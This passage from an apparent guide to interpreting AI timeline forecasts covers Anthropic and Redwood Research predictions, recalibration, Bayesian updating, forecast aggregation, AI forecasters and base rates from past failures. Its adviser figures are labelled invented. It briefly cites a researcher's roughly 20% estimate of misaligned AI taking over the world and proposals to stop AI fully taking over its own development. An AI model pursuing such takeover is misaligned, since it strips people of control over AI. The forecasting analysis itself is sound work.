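Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead a planner about the time between two milestones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave median dates for AI that contributes more to AI research than people do and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The dates were about three and a half years apart, but he expected the step between the milestones to take about 1.75 years if the first arrived before 2035. A planner who subtracted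 the medians would therefore expect to have twice as long to prepare. The medians are further apart because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate and push the later median back.

### With what probability?

In late 2025 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki announced that the company aimed to automate AI research by March 2028. He called this an internal goal and said the date might be quite wrong. A company may choose an ambitious goal to motivate its staff, so readers can't infer a 50% chance of success, or any other probability, from the goal alone.

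Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was clearer in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He gave a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He did not expect this in 2026, but he thought an AI might train its successor from start to finish "within a year or two", though perhaps only with a small model well behind the best ones. People who read a headline about such a demonstration could easily think the 60% prediction had come true.

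### On what conditions?

Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down. That omission may seem more important now than it did in April. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November he proposed legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Ars Technica that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day wait on AI self-improvement.

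Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of some advance if nobody deliberately slows AI development and a 30% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the overall probability is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%. The forecaster can truthfully report either 80%, which assumes no slowdown, or 70%, which allows for one, and a listener who doesn't know which was meant may be off by ten percentage points.

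### Amodei's "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He also expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do and how to design it, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. A caption in Fortune (2025) that week left out the "may" and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

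Amodei gave a date range, June to September 2025, but no probability for the 90% figure. He also didn't say whose code he meant or which code counted. The verdict on his prediction therefore depends on what a reader assumes about all three.

| What "the code" could mean | Evidence | True by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | No |
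| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Possibly |
| Code on particular Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams in October 2025 | Probably, for those teams |
| Code at most other businesses | About 20 to 40% in January 2026 | No |

The October estimates come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, in which Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff. The figure for other businesses is from Fortune (2026). Amodei told the businessman Marc Benioff in October that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

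The company's claims and its measurements continued to differ. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later Anthropic measured a share of just over 80%. Anthropic explains that its leaders' higher figures include scripts and experiments. It also says that its own method undercounts Claude's share, because the method misses some of Claude's code and because ordinary software automatically generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude.

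Amodei's prediction was wrong by a wide margin if he meant all software. If he meant code merged at Anthropic, it had come close to true by May 2026, eight months after his deadline. AI wrote only a few percent of that code before Claude Code came out in February 2025. A planner who dismissed the prediction in September 2025 would have been right about the deadline but could have missed one of the fastest changes in the industry.

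Even if the 90% prediction had been correct, the office would have learned little about its own question. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, and that the company would still be far from automating their jobs.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for national AI policy. In a post about them, the company wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the recommendations, it made the much weaker claim that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also wrote that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a talk that month, Amodei put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent" that it would arrive within two, three or maybe four years. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, compared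 the wording of several such documents in November 2025 and settled on a charitable reading of about a 50% chance by early 2027.

Anthropic was more specific about the event. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt worked out what such a system would have to be able to do:

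- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the scientific research that people could do remotely at most companies or laboratories, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

He proposed counting the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The AI doesn't have to be on sale, because Anthropic predicted only that it would exist. He gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

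Because July 2027 was a long way off, Greenblatt also worked backwards to earlier milestones. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, then do all of their work by December. Greenblatt himself forecast a gain of 1.75 times by the end of 2026, with AI typically completing tasks that take an engineer nearly a day.

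Progress in 2026 was faster than the trend behind his 6%. He had projected that METR's time horizons would reach 16 hours at a 50% success rate and three hours at 80% by the end of the year, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had reached both by May. In April, Redwood Research published his new estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which had risen from about 15% to a little under 30%. He said he had badly underestimated how well AI would do on large programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

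AI has had more trouble judging what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged Mythos Preview's idea better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Since deciding what to try is a large part of research, this is evidence against full automation by early 2027.

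Anthropic's leaders have since made statements that are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance. According to Semafor, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be two years away. Clark gave a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If powerful AI has to be able to automate AI research, as Greenblatt argues, then on Clark's figures the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 is at most 30%.

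As of December 2026, the prediction is still unresolved. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But in November he proposed preventing AI from fully taking over its own development, which implies that it has not yet done so. Greenblatt's test is still seven months away.

If Anthropic holds back its models and July passes without powerful AI, the company could say that its prediction would otherwise have come true, and nobody could check. Anthropic made no exception for a slowdown in its March 2025 prediction, so the office should count that outcome as a miss. But the office would learn little from the miss about how fast AI could have advanced.

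### Forecasters' incentives

Redwood Research points out that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate AI progress and to claim afterwards that its bold predictions were right. Greenblatt adds that the company's plan for reducing the danger from AI also depends on people trusting what it says about its models, so getting caught exaggerating would hurt the company. Critics have motives too, since a commentator who has said for years that AI is about to stall has a reputation to protect and an audience that likes hearing that.

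An umbrella seller who predicts rain every morning gives customers little reason to expect it, because the seller would say the same on a dry day. It may still rain, though, and customers can check the sky. Greenblatt checked the 90% claim in a similar way, by estimating how much of the code AI had written. Anthropic later published a lower figure than its own leaders had been giving, which is more convincing than another boast would have been. Greenblatt's 6% also ran against his interests in one respect. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years and wants society to prepare, and predicting early dates would help him make that case.

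People who make precise predictions risk being proved wrong, a risk avoided by someone who says only that AI is "overhyped". Greenblatt worried that his own criticism would encourage company leaders to stop making specific forecasts. The office should therefore put the same questions to sceptics. If a critic says that AI won't replace researchers "any time soon", the office needs to know whether that means a 5% or a 40% chance by the end of 2028.

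### Rewriting the adviser's forecast

The office now asks its adviser to fill in what the original forecast left out. All the details are invented.

| Question | The adviser's first version | The rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| What event? | AI that could replace the human researchers at a leading AI company | Losing its whole technical staff would slow progress at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI by less than 25% over six months |
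| Who judges it, and how? | Not stated | Two out of three outside evaluators, whom the office names now, after studying the company's records |
| By what date? | By the end of 2028 | The AI exists by 31 December 2028, whether or not the company has released it; the evaluators report by 30 June 2029 |
| With what probability? | 80% | 80%, including 45% by the end of 2027 |
| On what conditions? | Not stated | No government order or agreement between companies holds up the training of new models for more than three months in total |

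The 25% threshold is Ajeya Cotra's. No company will dismiss its researchers to measure the effect of losing them, so the evaluators will have to estimate it, for example from projects that AI ran with hardly any human help. They can ask the staff, but shouldn't rely on the answers alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get. If none of the companies lets the evaluators in, the office will record no result, and the adviser can't claim a success.

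The adviser had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's would not violate that assumption, but a six-month pause would, and the office would then stop relying on the 80%. The office still has to plan for a possible slowdown, so it also asks the adviser how likely one is and what the forecast would be if it happened.

The office can now compare the adviser with real forecasters. Clark's 60% or more is for AI that needs no people at all, which is harder to achieve than the office's event, so he might go higher on the office's question. In April Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading company would do better to fire all its AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave about 26% for a stricter test, in which firing them would slow progress by only about 5%. The office's threshold probably falls between these two,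 so Greenblatt's answer in April would have been between 26% and 30%. He and the adviser are 50 points apart because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, and different definitions can't explain that gap.

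## How much weight to give a forecaster

The adviser gives an 80% probability to an event that Greenblatt put at 26 to 30% in April. The office can't wait until 2029 to see who was right, so it needs a way to turn someone else's forecast into its own estimate. It can correct the probability, correct the dates, or treat the forecast as one piece of evidence among others. These methods need different data, and for the adviser's 80% they give answers ranging from 33% to 67%.

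### Correcting the probability

Overconfident forecasters give probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. Recalibration pulls such forecasts back by a fixed rule, which an analyst estimates from the forecaster's record. The rule works on odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, because 80 divided by 20 is 4. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one, the rule is:

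logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

The number a moves every forecast up or down. Forecasts become less extreme when b is below 1 and more extreme when it is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the rule takes the square root of the odds. A stated 90%, or 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, which is 75%. The adviser's 80%, or 4 to 1, becomes 2 to 1, which is 67%.

*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) explains how to estimate a and b. The analyst collects past probabilities and outcomes, then finds the values of a and b that would have made those outcomes most likely. The best a makes the average forecast match the share of events that happened. The best b depends on how well the forecaster distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. A forecaster who needs no correction has a = 0 and b = 1.

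The office has too little data for this. Suppose the adviser had made 40 forecasts at 80% and 27 had come true. The true success rate could plausibly be anything from a little over 50% to about 80%, so the office couldn't rule out that the adviser was well calibrated. The office also can't estimate a and b separately if every forecast is 80%, because many pairs of values would correct the forecasts equally well.

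Guthrie and Franck found a similar limit with a season of ice hockey predictions. They produced two corrected sets of probabilities, one ranging from 26% to 78% and the other from 10% to 91%. Their test gave the narrower set a 99% chance of being well calibrated and the wider set a 95% chance, so a whole season of results did little to show how bold the forecasts should be. The method also assumes that outcomes are independent, which is rarely true in AI.

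Setting a to zero pulls every forecast towards 50%, so a stated 2% chance that the AI arrives next month would become 12.5%. It makes more sense to pull forecasts towards the rate at which such events usually happen. If the office thinks that rate is 20%, it can set a to −0.69, and the same b of 0.5 then turns the adviser's 80% into 50%. But *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a blog post on combining predictions, recommends using a historical rate only where there is convincing evidence that it stays fairly constant, and nobody has such evidence about AI that replaces researchers.

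### Correcting the dates

When company leaders have said "six months," the wait has usually been six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as stated. If the same multiple holds for longer promises, something promised in 12 months would take 12 to 36.

The office can stretch the adviser's whole forecast in this way. If k is 1, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028, 24 months from the start of 2027, remains 80%. If k is 2, it is the adviser's figure for 12 months, 45%. If k is 3, it is the adviser's figure for eight months, or 30% if the probability for 2027 is spread evenly over the year. An office that considers the three values of k equally likely would average the three probabilities and get 52%.

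The table compares this with simply moving every date back by a year. All the figures are invented.

| AI arrives by the end of | Adviser | Every date one year later | Average of k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 45% | 0% | 28% |
| 2028 | 80% | 45% | 52% |
| 2029 | 86% | 80% | 65% |
| 2035 | 94% | 93% | 89% |

Moving every date back by a year leaves the forecast as confident as before and rules out 2027. Ruling out 2027 is dangerous for an office with a programme that takes a year to set up. Even when a forecaster's predictions usually come true late, some come true on time, so that record is a reason to be less sure of the date as well as to expect a later one. The last column reflects this, with 28% still in 2027 and 35% after 2029, compared with the adviser's 14% after 2029.

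The office can estimate k only from past promises with known arrival dates. This excludes promises still outstanding, which may turn out to be the latest of all, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Multiplying by k also always gives an arrival date, so it can't allow for promises that are never kept. The same record fits another rule, that promises slip by up to a year whatever their length, so a 12-month promise would take 12 to 24 months. The office can tell which rule is right only by comparing promises of different lengths.

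### Treating the forecast as evidence

The office can instead start from its own estimate and ask how far the adviser's statement should move it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the statement is if the event is coming as it is if the event isn't. Suppose the office starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the adviser makes confident statements like this one before 60% of the advances that arrive on time and before 30% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the office's probability rises to 33%.

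If the adviser had stayed silent, the office should have lowered its estimate from 20% to 12.5%, because the adviser stays silent about 40% of the advances that arrive and 70% of those that don't. An adviser who calls every advance imminent has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their predictions shouldn't change the office's estimate. To raise the estimate from 20% to 80%, a prediction would need a ratio of 16. An adviser could reach that ratio by predicting 80% of the advances that arrive and only 5% of those that don't.

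Both inputs are judgments, which is the method's weak point. With the same ratio of 2, an office that starts at 10% ends at 18%, and one that starts at 40% ends at 57%. The office may also count evidence twice. If it based its 20% on the same trends the adviser relies on, the adviser's statement adds little and the ratio should be closer to 1.

The adviser has almost no checkable past forecasts, so the office uses Bayes' rule and takes 33% as its working estimate. Like the adviser's 80%, this assumes that nobody delays the training of new models by more than three months in total. The office also tests its plans against the alternative estimates of 52% and 67%. It shouldn't apply the corrections one after another, because each adjusts for the same overconfidence.

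### Forecasters who have been too slow

All these corrections lowered the adviser's number, but the office also hears from people who have underestimated AI, and the same formulas can raise their numbers. If events that a forecaster gives 10% happen 25% of the time, the right correction triples the odds (a = 1.1 and b = 1), so that forecaster's 20% would become 43%.

The office can't take this correction from the persuasion tournament's results in the table of AI achievements. Superforecasters gave those achievements an average probability of only 9.7%, but the table includes only events that happened. A fair estimate of a also needs the events that they gave about 10% and that did not happen.

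A forecaster who has expected progress to be slower than it was has a k below 1, and one large miss can make k far too small. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected to wait about 30 years for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank, and it took less than two, so their k is about 0.06. Applying that k to the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI would have moved the date when machines do every task better than people to early 2025.

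To apply Bayes' rule, the office should ask how surprising a statement is coming from the person who makes it. Suppose a commentator who has dismissed rapid progress for years now gives the office's event an even chance. That statement may be six times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. A ratio of 6 would raise the office's estimate from 20% to 60%.

Repeated revisions in one direction also suggest that a forecaster is adjusting too slowly. Forecasters who make full use of what they know shouldn't be able to guess which way they will next revise, because if they could, they would revise now. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on a definition easier to meet than most. This long run of earlier dates suggests that the crowd adjusted too slowly, but the evidence is weakened because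 the success of language models could account for most of the run.

### Combining several forecasters

The office also has an estimate from the more cautious forecaster, who gives a 45% chance by the end of 2028. The plain average of 45% and the adviser's 80% is 62.5%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 64%, so the choice of averaging method makes little difference here.

The choice of averaging method matters when one forecaster is nearly certain. Suppose the adviser says 80% and a sceptic says 2%. The plain average is 41%, but averaging the log-odds gives 22%. If the sceptic says 0.01%, the plain average falls only to 40%, while the log-odds method gives 2%. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to a forecaster who has good reason to be nearly certain, but it also lets one reckless forecaster decide the result.

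One remedy is to recalibrate each forecaster before averaging. Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, tested a version that also allowed for differences between individuals. It improved the Brier score by 28.2% over simple averaging and beat simple averaging on 85% of the problems. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. But the method needs a track record for each forecaster, which the office doesn't have.

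A group may also know more than its average forecast suggests. Suppose two people both start at 50%, find entirely separate evidence and each arrive at 70%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would be at 84%. Analysts therefore sometimes extremize an average, pushing it further towards 0% or 100%. A theorem in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) implies that this is likely to help when the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group as a whole. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), extremizing has improved forecasts of international events, but many of the techniques are ad hoc.

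The office shouldn't extremize here. Averaging the forecasts of the adviser, the cautious forecaster and the sceptic, who gives 2%, in log-odds produces 29%. Doubling the log-odds would lower that to 14%. If the AI is on its way, extremizing would make a poor forecast much worse. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* describes this danger for averages on the wrong side of 50%.

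Weighting forecasters by their records is safer when those records are available. If, based on their records, the cautious forecaster got three times the adviser's weight, combining their log-odds would give 55% instead of 64%. But with only a handful of past forecasts, the weights would mostly reflect luck, so equal weights are a better starting point.

### Forecasters who share evidence

Ten people who all say 80% may have only one or two independent reasons between them. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent forecasters that n equally good but correlated ones are worth:

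effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, ten forecasters are worth about 1.8 independent forecasters, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

Ignoring evidence that forecasters share can do more damage than choosing the wrong kind of average. Suppose an office puts the probability of an event at 20%, and three advisers each make a statement with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of it. If their evidence is independent, the ratios multiply to 8 and the office should raise its estimate to 67%. If all three based their opinion on the same chart, the combined ratio is still 2 and the office should raise its estimate only to 33%.

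The AI Futures Project and Greenblatt both use METR's time horizons, so an error in METR's measurements would affect both forecasts. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar mistakes. Sceptics who read and quote one another can also make similar mistakes.

Nobody can measure r for forecasts of AGI, because forecasters' errors can't be measured until the outcome is known. But the office can ask each forecaster how much they would change their forecast if METR withdrew its time horizon estimates. Forecasters who would all change theirs a lot should together count as little more than one. A forecaster who relies on different evidence, such as direct observation of research teams, adds more than another member of that group would, even with a slightly worse record.

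### Whether short-term skill carries over

A forecaster may have an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead but no record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know more about AI than superforecasters do but lack their forecasting expertise. They find no empirical basis for deciding whether subject knowledge or forecasting expertise matters more.

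Knowing the subject has not led forecasters to agree either. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI solved one the following year. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risk from AI after months of discussion.

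Some skill probably carries over, because long forecasts contain short ones. The office can ask the adviser to split the 80% into parts. Suppose the adviser gives a 90% chance that AI passes certain demanding tests of research work by the end of 2028 and, if it does, an 89% chance that it can also replace the researchers by then. These multiply to about 80%. A good record of forecasting benchmark results supports the 90% but is little evidence for the 89%. If the office keeps the 90% but lowers the 89% to 50%, its overall forecast becomes 45%.

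This assumes that AI can't replace the researchers without passing the tests, and the 50% is only a guess. But the split shows which part of the forecast to discount. It also allows for error in both directions. In mathematics, AI went from high test scores to solving open problems much sooner than Todd had expected.

### Which signals hold up best

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, so the office may prefer to rely on other evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate six signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent they are.

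| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power alone doesn't produce ability |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ, and the people who forecast are not typical |
| Scaling laws (steady gains from more computing power and data) | Medium | The pattern could break if methods change |
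| Predictions of a specific date | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Researchers disagree about how AI will spread |

The ratings don't measure accuracy. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Researchers can measure that growth well, but they can't tell from it how much computing power the office's event requires.

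Two of the "high" ratings should probably be lower. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing the most are often those making the boldest forecasts, and that some may be spending for fear of falling behind a rival. Forecasts that move together may also be reacting to the same new models, in which case they are less independent than the rating suggests. The adviser's forecast of 80% by the end of 2028 still belongs in one of the two lowest rows. The office has more reason to believe that AI of this kind is getting closer than that it will arrive in any particular year.

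### AI systems as forecasters

The office could also ask an AI. On short-term questions, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest that summer. A gap that small could easily be chance. The score depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, so a gap of 0.26 points is roughly the difference between giving the outcome 60.2% and 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or roughly the difference between 73% and 60%.

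Four of the professionals, out of ten, individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than a team of the best ten systems did. This favours choosing forecasters by their record over adding as many as possible.

AI systems have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, and AFP reported in October that they had finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but considers tournament placings weaker evidence than a head-to-head test.

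The results on ForecastBench are harder to interpret. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. It also reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above their median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no AI had done before. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores are two years old and come from superforecasters who mostly worked alone and updated little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in whether AI has matched them.

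Good Judgment also raises the possibility that entrants copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with market prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

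It matters to the office whether an AI system's accurate forecasts come from copying good market prices, although for most purposes it wouldn't. No market has a record on questions like the office's, so any price the system copied for them would be another untested opinion.

There is no more evidence for AI systems than for people that skill at short-term forecasting extends to forecasting AGI. AI systems have also learned from much the same papers and posts that human forecasters read, and several may run on the same underlying model. If five of them agree with the adviser, the office should not treat their forecasts as five additional independent opinions.

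The office can still use AI systems for questions that will soon have answers. De Neufville estimates that such a system can do a week of his research in half an hour. So each quarter the office gives an AI system and the adviser the same 20 short-term questions about AI, and neither sees the other's answers. By the end of 2027 the office should have about 60 checked forecasts from each, which is enough to detect severe overconfidence. It can then replace its assumed b of 0.5 with an estimate, at least for short-term questions.

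## What earlier false alarms show and do not show

The office's finance director (also invented) thinks that the working estimate of 33% is far too high. The director's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For about 70 years, people have predicted that human-level AI would arrive by some date.
2. Every time the date has passed, the prediction has been wrong.
3. The adviser's prediction is of the same kind.
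4. So the adviser's prediction is probably wrong too.

The office already accepts that the AI will probably not arrive by the end of 2028, since it puts the chance at 33%. The dispute is about whether the old failures justify a much lower estimate.

The second premise is true, but it gives the office less evidence than it seems to. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction that it would arrive by a date now past must be wrong, so the list of failures would look the same whether the AI was going to arrive tomorrow or never. The failures also aren't independent, because they all follow from the single fact that nobody has built the AI yet.

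The argument is stronger as a claim about forecasters. Herbert Simon was confident in 1965, when human-level AI was nowhere near, so a forecaster's confidence may have little to do with how close it is. The director could say that the adviser would be predicting imminent AI regardless of what was happening in the laboratories. If that is right, the office should return to the probability it would have given imminent AI without the adviser's prediction, but it has no reason to go lower.

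### What repeated false alarms do to the next one

If a forecaster always warns when the event is near, and half the time when it isn't, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio is 1 if they warn every year regardless.

The office can estimate how often a forecaster raises false alarms by tracking its warnings over time. Suppose the office is sure the forecaster would warn if the event were near, but at first considers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the forecaster then warns in each of n uneventful years, the office's best estimate of the rate becomes (n + 1) / (n + 2). The figures in the table are invented.

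| False alarms so far, one every year | Estimated false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of the next alarm | Office's estimate after the next alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 8 | 90% | 1.11 | 22% |
| 18 | 95% | 1.05 | 21% |

Each false alarm makes the next alarm weaker evidence, but the estimate never falls below the 20% that the office started with. An alarm would lower it only if the forecaster warned more often when the event was far away than when it was near. A company might do this by boasting mainly when progress was slow and it needed investors. If it boasted before 30% of real advances and 60% of the time otherwise, a boast should lower the estimate from 20% to 11%. But the finance director can't show such a pattern from a list of failed predictions, because the list contains no cases where the event was near.

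A sceptic's excellent record can be just as uninformative. *Rock is Strong*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses a security guard who hears noises in a building that hardly anyone wants to rob. If burglars come once in 15 years and the guard hears a noise every night, he can blame the wind every time and be right more than 99.9% of the time, but he would be useless as a guard. Someone who has said "not this year" about human-level AI every year since 1956 has always been right, but their forecasts also have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would have said the same thing whether or not it was about to arrive.

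How much a false alarm should reduce trust in a forecaster depends on how confident the forecaster was. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be fatal.

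Alexander gives a similar example with numbers. Some people warned that each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Suppose one theory puts that risk at 2% for each new type, another puts it at zero, and the two start out equally likely. After three new types and no nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. It would take 69 new types without an attack to bring it down to 20%. If the first theory had put the risk at 50% each time, its probability would have fallen to 11% after three.

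By this reasoning, Simon's forecasting method should lose a lot of credibility, and people who said a new AI model might be dangerous should lose only a little.

### A base rate from failure so far

Even if the office ignores every alarm, it needs a starting estimate. It could use the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated by asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Under this rule, if something has not happened in N tries, the chance that it happens on the next try is 1 / (N + 2).

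The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same on every try, and that before the first try every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely. This is the same as adding two imaginary tries to the record, one success and one failure. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, so the record has 70 years without human-level AI, each counted as a failed try. With the imaginary tries, that makes one success in 72, or a 1.4% chance for 2027. After N failed years, the chance of success within the next k years is k / (N + k + 1), which gives 2/73, or 2.7%, by the end of 2028. The office's event is narrower than human-level AI and could come sooner, so these figures are only a rough guide.

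Estimates from Laplace's rule may also be too high. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, offer a correction for applying the rule to events over time. But the larger problem is that the initial 50% ignores everything people knew before they started. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson gives the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, which the rule would have given a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

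Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a chance taken from comparable projects. If that chance is 1/M, the chance of success in the next year after N failed years is 1 / (M + N). Davidson's preferred figure for AGI is 1/300, which falls to 1/370, or about 0.3% a year, after 70 failed years.

Under the formula, past failures add little to an extremely sceptical forecast. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would now be at 1 in 1,070, so almost all of their scepticism was already there in 1956. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 gives reason to doubt very high probabilities for the near future, but can't by itself justify a figure below about 5% for the period to 2036. Anyone who goes lower must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

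### Counting effort instead of years

Laplace's rule gives 1970 as much weight as 2026, even though there were few AI researchers in 1970 and their computers were weak. Davidson also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. The table shows the resulting 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as one try | Central estimate | High estimate, ignoring failures before 2000 |
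|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in all the years of work that AI researchers have done | 8% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system | 15% | 28% |

The lower rows give higher chances because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown quickly, so each recent year contains more tries. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, compared with about 4% a year for the number of researchers in all American research and development. Computing power had become far cheaper, and companies were spending more on it.

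The date from which failures are counted also matters. Computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable only around 2000. If AGI needs that much, the failures of the 1960s are no more informative than failed attempts to reach the Moon before anyone had rockets. Late starting dates get half the weight in the central estimate of 15%.

Davidson combined the three methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. That estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Spreading the 4.6% evenly over the remaining years gives a little under 1% for 2027 and 2028 together.

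One commenter on Davidson's post objected that the "tries" aren't independent, because technology improves and makes success more likely over time. Davidson had tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances of success in the early years, but after about five decades its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The later estimates were close because neither model includes information about how many steps remain.

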